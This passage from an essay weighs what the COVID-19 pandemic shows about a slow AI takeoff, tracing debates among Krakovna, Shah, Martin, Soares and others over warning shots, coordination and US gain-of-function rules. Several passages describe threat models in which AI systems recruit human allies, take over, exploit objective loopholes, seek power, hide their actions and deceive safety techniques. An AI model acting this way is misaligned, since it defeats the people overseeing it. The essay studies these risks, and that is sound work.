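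Shah was more hopeful. He thought institutions might try terrible policies, notice that they were terrible and fix them. He said he would defend the claim that the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff is below 80%, and probably below 50%. His reason was that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. These are upper limits based on that one consideration, not his overall estimate of the risk. In the same discussion, Wei Dai noted that prominent researchers had published estimates of 1% to 10% for a catastrophe, while another commenter put the chance that unaligned AI would end civilization, or do something similar, at around 75%.

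That kind of coordination would require the timely agreement that Krakovna doubted. When 80,000 Hours asked Shah why he did not prioritize slowing AI down, he said that by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause was that people do not agree AI is going to take over. He thought good scientific evidence would do most to change that, but he did not expect to see it because he thinks a takeover is unlikely. His reason for optimism in 2020 therefore holds only if evidence of any real danger arrives early and convinces the people who would have to stop.

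### Objections from the pessimists

Dai thought Krakovna had been too hopeful. Dai expected AI risk to become politicized and a dangerous system to easily find human "allies" to help it block an effective response. A virus can't recruit allies, so AI is the harder problem in this respect. Dai also questioned whether institutions might improve, which was the condition in Krakovna's conclusion, because political dysfunction is so well known that people would already have found and applied any easy fix.

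Dai's prediction about politics had not clearly come true by 2023, when one reader of Barnett's essay was surprised by how little politicization there had been. Dai's idea about allies resembles a view Barnett later expressed in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He expected unaligned AIs to integrate into society and campaign for legal rights, and thought they would be unlikely to overthrow governments by force. Partly for this reason, he became more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation. Dai and Barnett both expect unaligned AIs to work through human politics, but they disagree about how bad that would be.

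Other arguments challenge the premise that a slow takeoff has an advantage. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared a fast takeoff to switching on a particle collider or testing the first atom bomb. Such projects have a clear moment of danger, so people have an obvious time to stop and check. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without carefully assessing the risk. This guess is based on very few examples.

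One of Krakovna's commenters argued that a slow takeoff might be worse, because a head start gives less of an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers of an aligned system are six months ahead of their rivals, and that keeping it aligned halves its capability. If AI capability doubles every month, six months is a 64-fold lead, and the aligned system is still 32 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles once a year, the lead is only 1.4-fold, and the aligned system ends up about 30% less capable than an unaligned rival. Institutions would then have to prevent unaligned systems, or quickly shut them down, for long enough to let the aligned ones pull ahead. How well governments act under pressure would matter even more, which would make the response to COVID-19 in 2020 relevant again.

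## How did later writers use the comparison, and did Krakovna's view change?

Most readers of Krakovna's post were people who already worried about AI. Shah summarised it in issue 104 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, on 18 June 2020. A LessWrong moderator "curated" it, or recommended it to the whole site, and called the comparison with a slow takeoff in particular "surprisingly apt". In early 2022 the site's users voted on which posts from 2020 had made a significant intellectual contribution. They nominated 400, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, and Krakovna's was among the 121 that reached the final vote.

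The list of links under *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* shows nine other posts and comments, all on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, and would not include citations elsewhere. Two of the nine, one by Sammy Martin and one by Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, develop the comparison at some length, but each mentions Krakovna only briefly before making its own argument. Other writers reached similar conclusions without citing her.

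### A strong reaction that came late

Two weeks after Krakovna's post, Sammy Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks), called it a good summary of the more obvious lessons. He agreed that governments had prepared badly and reacted slowly, but he and other pessimists had expected that. He was surprised by how strongly governments and ordinary people reacted once the danger was plain.

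Martin collected forecasts that had turned out too pessimistic. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, who later commented on Krakovna's post, predicted that 190 to 760 million people would eventually die. By June, Good Judgment's forecasters put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. According to Martin, behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected.

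Some of the pessimism came from bad medical data. Early figures implied that 10% to 20% of infected people would need hospital care, but a later estimate was 4.4%. Martin thought this could explain why people overestimated deaths, but not why they expected the virus to spread unchecked, since early estimates of its contagiousness were about right. His case looks a little weaker in hindsight, because most people probably did catch the virus eventually. But many caught it after vaccination had made it less deadly, so delaying infection still saved a great many lives.

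He called the late reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel that means roughly "we who are about to die don't want to". He argued that people and governments have a stronger short-term aversion to danger than pessimists assumed, but that it fades when the threat is no longer imminent.

The effect can hold an epidemic in a rough balance. R is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 1, 1,000 new cases lead to another 1,000. After five rounds of infection, 1,000 cases become 243,000 if R is 3, or about 170 if R is 0.7. Martin noticed that R had stayed suspiciously close to 1 in the United States, which had no coordinated national response. Following a suggestion by Scott Alexander, he explained this as a control system, like a thermostat. When cases rise, frightened people stay at home and R falls below 1. Cases then fall,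 people relax and go out, and R climbs again. Five weeks later he reported that R in the United States had completed about one cycle around 1.

Planning could then lower R further. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's brought it to 0.4. Martin thought the effects of fear and planning added together, so even modest foresight could make a large difference where fear was already holding R near 1.

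Whether a late reaction is enough depends on the threat. Martin compared COVID-19 with a less contagious virus, with an R of 1.5 to 2 if nobody did anything, and a far more contagious one with an R of 8. COVID-19 had an R of 3 to 4 without any measures, and the European lockdowns cut it by about 80%. By rough arithmetic, the same cut would bring an R of 2 down to 0.4, and the outbreak would collapse even though governments had barely reacted three weeks earlier. An R of 8 would fall only to 1.6, and new cases would still grow tenfold in five rounds of infection.

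Martin imagined a slow takeoff in which some warning sign gets slightly worse every day for a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them, nobody learns much from smaller disasters, and governments and major news organisations say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict AI development either just before the crisis or just after it is too late.

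This challenges Krakovna's conclusion that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. If Martin is right, warning helps even when institutions waste most of it, provided that enough time remains for panic to do some good, and a fast takeoff might not leave that time. But he did not estimate how much time AI would require, and he suspected that people might react less strongly to a technology than to disease, which humans remember and instinctively find disgusting.

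One commenter offered a simpler explanation for the events of March 2020, which was that staying at home also protected the person who did it. People did not need to care about others or trust their government to cut their contacts. This would explain why most governments did so little in January and February, when this private motive was absent. It would also mean that the same response cannot be relied on for dangers where caution does not protect the person who takes it. For example, an AI company that stops training a model gives up revenue and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build.

 

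Another commenter doubted that late restrictions would work for long. By the time people panicked, developers might need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to reach superintelligent AI, and better algorithms could close that gap despite a ban. The ban might then work for several years at most. In Martin's terms, this commenter expected AI to behave like the virus with an R of 8.

### When the lessons carry over

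Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, left that work for a full year to help with the response to COVID-19. He and Leech thought that lessons from the pandemic could carry over to another large risk under four conditions:

- The crisis unfolds over weeks or years, rather than seconds or hours.
- Governments have some role in it.
- People can see at least part of the danger.
- The general population is involved in some way.

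A gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but can still regulate meets all four, while an AI system that breaks out of a laboratory and takes over within hours meets almost none. When a reader asked for examples in between, Kulveit suggested that companies might hand more and more of their decisions to AI, or that an AI system built for hacking might cause a major disaster that the world then reacts to.

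These conditions are a useful filter, but the first is imprecise because "weeks or years" covers both the medium and slow takeoffs that Krakovna had distinguished in her reply to Barnett.

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech's *Case for emergency response teams* (2022) argued that crises make unthinkable policies possible, as when Western countries closed their borders and ordered people to stay at home, and that people with a plan and a team ready can influence what happens. It proposed a standing reserve of 30 to 50 people, including researchers, managers, lawyers and policy specialists, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would keep money in the bank and its legal paperwork current, run exercises of one or two weeks every year, and employ somebody to watch for signs of a crisis.

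Kulveit and Leech based the proposal on their experience with Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy group they had helped launch during the pandemic. Its members advised legislators and international bodies, but it was often short of project managers, and Kulveit and Leech thought it would have achieved much more if the team had trained together beforehand. That lesson is reasonable, but one group's experience does not show how much such a team could change a government's decisions. The plan also fits Martin's account well. If the strong reaction will come late whatever anyone does, it makes sense to prepare something sensible for frightened governments to adopt.

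### Would an AI warning shot change policy?

Nate Soares drew a much bleaker lesson, without citing Krakovna. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who try to find ways to do the most good, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he judged that the practice run had failed.

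Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. He thought this should be easy to ban, because governments often pay for the work, few people have a stake in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Yet he wrote that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" despite a "valiant effort". He considered AI a harder problem, because it has enormous commercial forces behind it and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract. He reasoned that if the world could not coordinate on gain-of-function research after such a warning, it would not coordinate on AI.

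Soares had some sympathy for one reply, that the right advisers were still too junior and would have more influence in twenty years. But he said people who counted on this had to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that COVID-19 was only one example. He thought some hope remained, perhaps 10%, because governments are large and inconsistent and may handle a hard problem well after bungling an easier one. He asked for examples of governments handling something harder than a pandemic well. Another commenter offered the example of nuclear weapons, which have spread very slowly even though many countries had strong reasons to want them.

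Kaj Sotala recalled a less comforting pattern from Anders Sandberg's research: things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons turned out to be of little use in modern warfare, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but a great many people want powerful AI. Sandberg's pattern also makes the lack of action on gain-of-function research look worse, since hardly anyone outside a few laboratories wanted that research.

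Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, hoped warning shots would change the behaviour of companies that already took the risk seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and had never expected them to work mainly through governments. Shah said much the same, adding that a clear warning would lead to more work on alignment and make it easier to persuade companies to use particular safety techniques. The pandemic offers little evidence about this, because it had no equivalent of the small group of companies building AI. Axios later reported doubts among employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. These hint at the kind of effect Hubinger had in mind, although they had not yet determined what the companies would do.

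Two people who replied to Soares tried to put numbers on the question. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated the chance that warning shots would turn a future otherwise heading for disaster into a flourishing one. He gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would occur, 50% that people working on alignment would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference. The product is about 0.7%.

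Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot much less likely, at under 10%. But he gave an 80% chance that one would lead to more spending on alignment and more caution, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Together his figures imply a chance of up to 5.6%, about eight times Lifland's, mainly because he was far more hopeful about the last step. Lifland called his own 5% for that step a quick gut-level guess, and raising it to 20% would bring his total to 2.6%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which nobody can learn from a pandemic. Larsen was also optimistic partly because he expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment after a warning shot. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, offered to bet against that.

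### Gain-of-function research after 2025

Krakovna used the same example before Soares did. In her review of the post after Omicron appeared, she wrote that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory and was therefore a warning sign about gain-of-function research. She added that she knew of no significant new initiative to ban such research. Both remarks are now out of date.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered American funding agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A full policy followed in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, called it the federal government's first "explicit prohibition" on such work (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*). The United States had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 but lifted the pause three years later.

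The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) described the rules in detail in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*. The rules ban federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, will assess doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The policy largely excludes privately funded research, and regulating it would require a new law from Congress.

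Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that it could prove too lax or too strict. Huxiu also reported that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease.

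Soares can no longer use gain-of-function research as an example of governments doing approximately nothing, because the United States has taken quite drastic action. But he had asked for worldwide coordination, and one country's refusal to fund certain experiments falls well short of that. The timing is not encouraging for a slow takeoff either. Trump's order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the full policy came more than six years after, both longer than the four years in Christiano's definition.

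The policy also shows that a government can act on a warning without agreeing on what the warning was. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, and many think it passed to people from animals. Salgado, writing for the conservative site PJ Media, was almost certain that it came from a laboratory and presented the ban as a response. Soares had wondered whether expert advisers would slowly gain influence. A change of government probably mattered more here, and it produced a blunter policy than many experts wanted.

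The policy's ban on funding for "mirror life" is more hopeful. Mirror life refers to microbes that scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural organisms, and which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so the government acted without an accident to prompt it. Krakovna complained that cheap precautions of this kind were missing before 2020. The ban also fits Sandberg's pattern, since few people stand to lose much from it.

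### Krakovna's later views

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports Krakovna's survey of eight unnamed members of DeepMind's alignment team about Yudkowsky's arguments that advanced AI would probably end in ruin. His claim that the world cannot simply decide not to build general AI was among the most divisive. One person thought cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might buy time. Another thought a worldwide agreement very unlikely but noted that extreme things can happen in politics when circumstances are extreme enough, which is close to Martin's point. A third rejected Yudkowsky's claim that people stay optimistic until they meet hard evidence of difficulty, and cited the caution of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration.

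The team's account of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe still included Krakovna's old worry. In the scenario they thought most likely if a catastrophe happens, a system learns the wrong goal during training. It may exploit a loophole in the objective its developers gave it, like the boat that circled for turbo boosts, or learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. The system then seeks power and hides what it is doing. Decision-makers may fail to understand this in time if society responds inadequately to warning shots.

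These warning shots are signs that a model can plan towards a goal, understands its own situation, or deceives its developers. They are harder for the public to see than the warnings about COVID-19 were, so somebody has to look for them. When Krakovna presented the team's strategy in early 2023, she said that if researchers found evidence of systems deceiving their safety techniques, they could use it to build demonstrations for decision-makers. In effect, the team hoped to produce some of the warning signs itself before a disaster happened.

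In an interview published in January 2023, Krakovna said she felt "somewhat more optimistic about cooperation in general" than Soares's institute, which was very pessimistic about coordination. Because she was comparing herself with the institute, the remark isn't evidence that her view had changed since 2020. She thought cooperation between Western AI companies was possible and "definitely worth trying". She said global cooperation would be harder and might not be necessary.

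In her late 2023 retrospective on the survey, Krakovna wrote that she had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation after a year of progress on governance and "broad endorsement of the risks". She also thought language models at the time were surprisingly little inclined to pursue their own goals, given how capable they were. She thought their ability to deceive lagged slightly behind their usefulness for safety research, but warned that this could change.

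The remark about endorsement is most relevant to her 2020 worry that consensus would come late. By 2023 many scientists and several governments had stopped dismissing the risks. Her shift was modest, like the "minor update" she had made in the other direction because of COVID-19, and it was more about whether countries would cooperate than whether they would do so competently.
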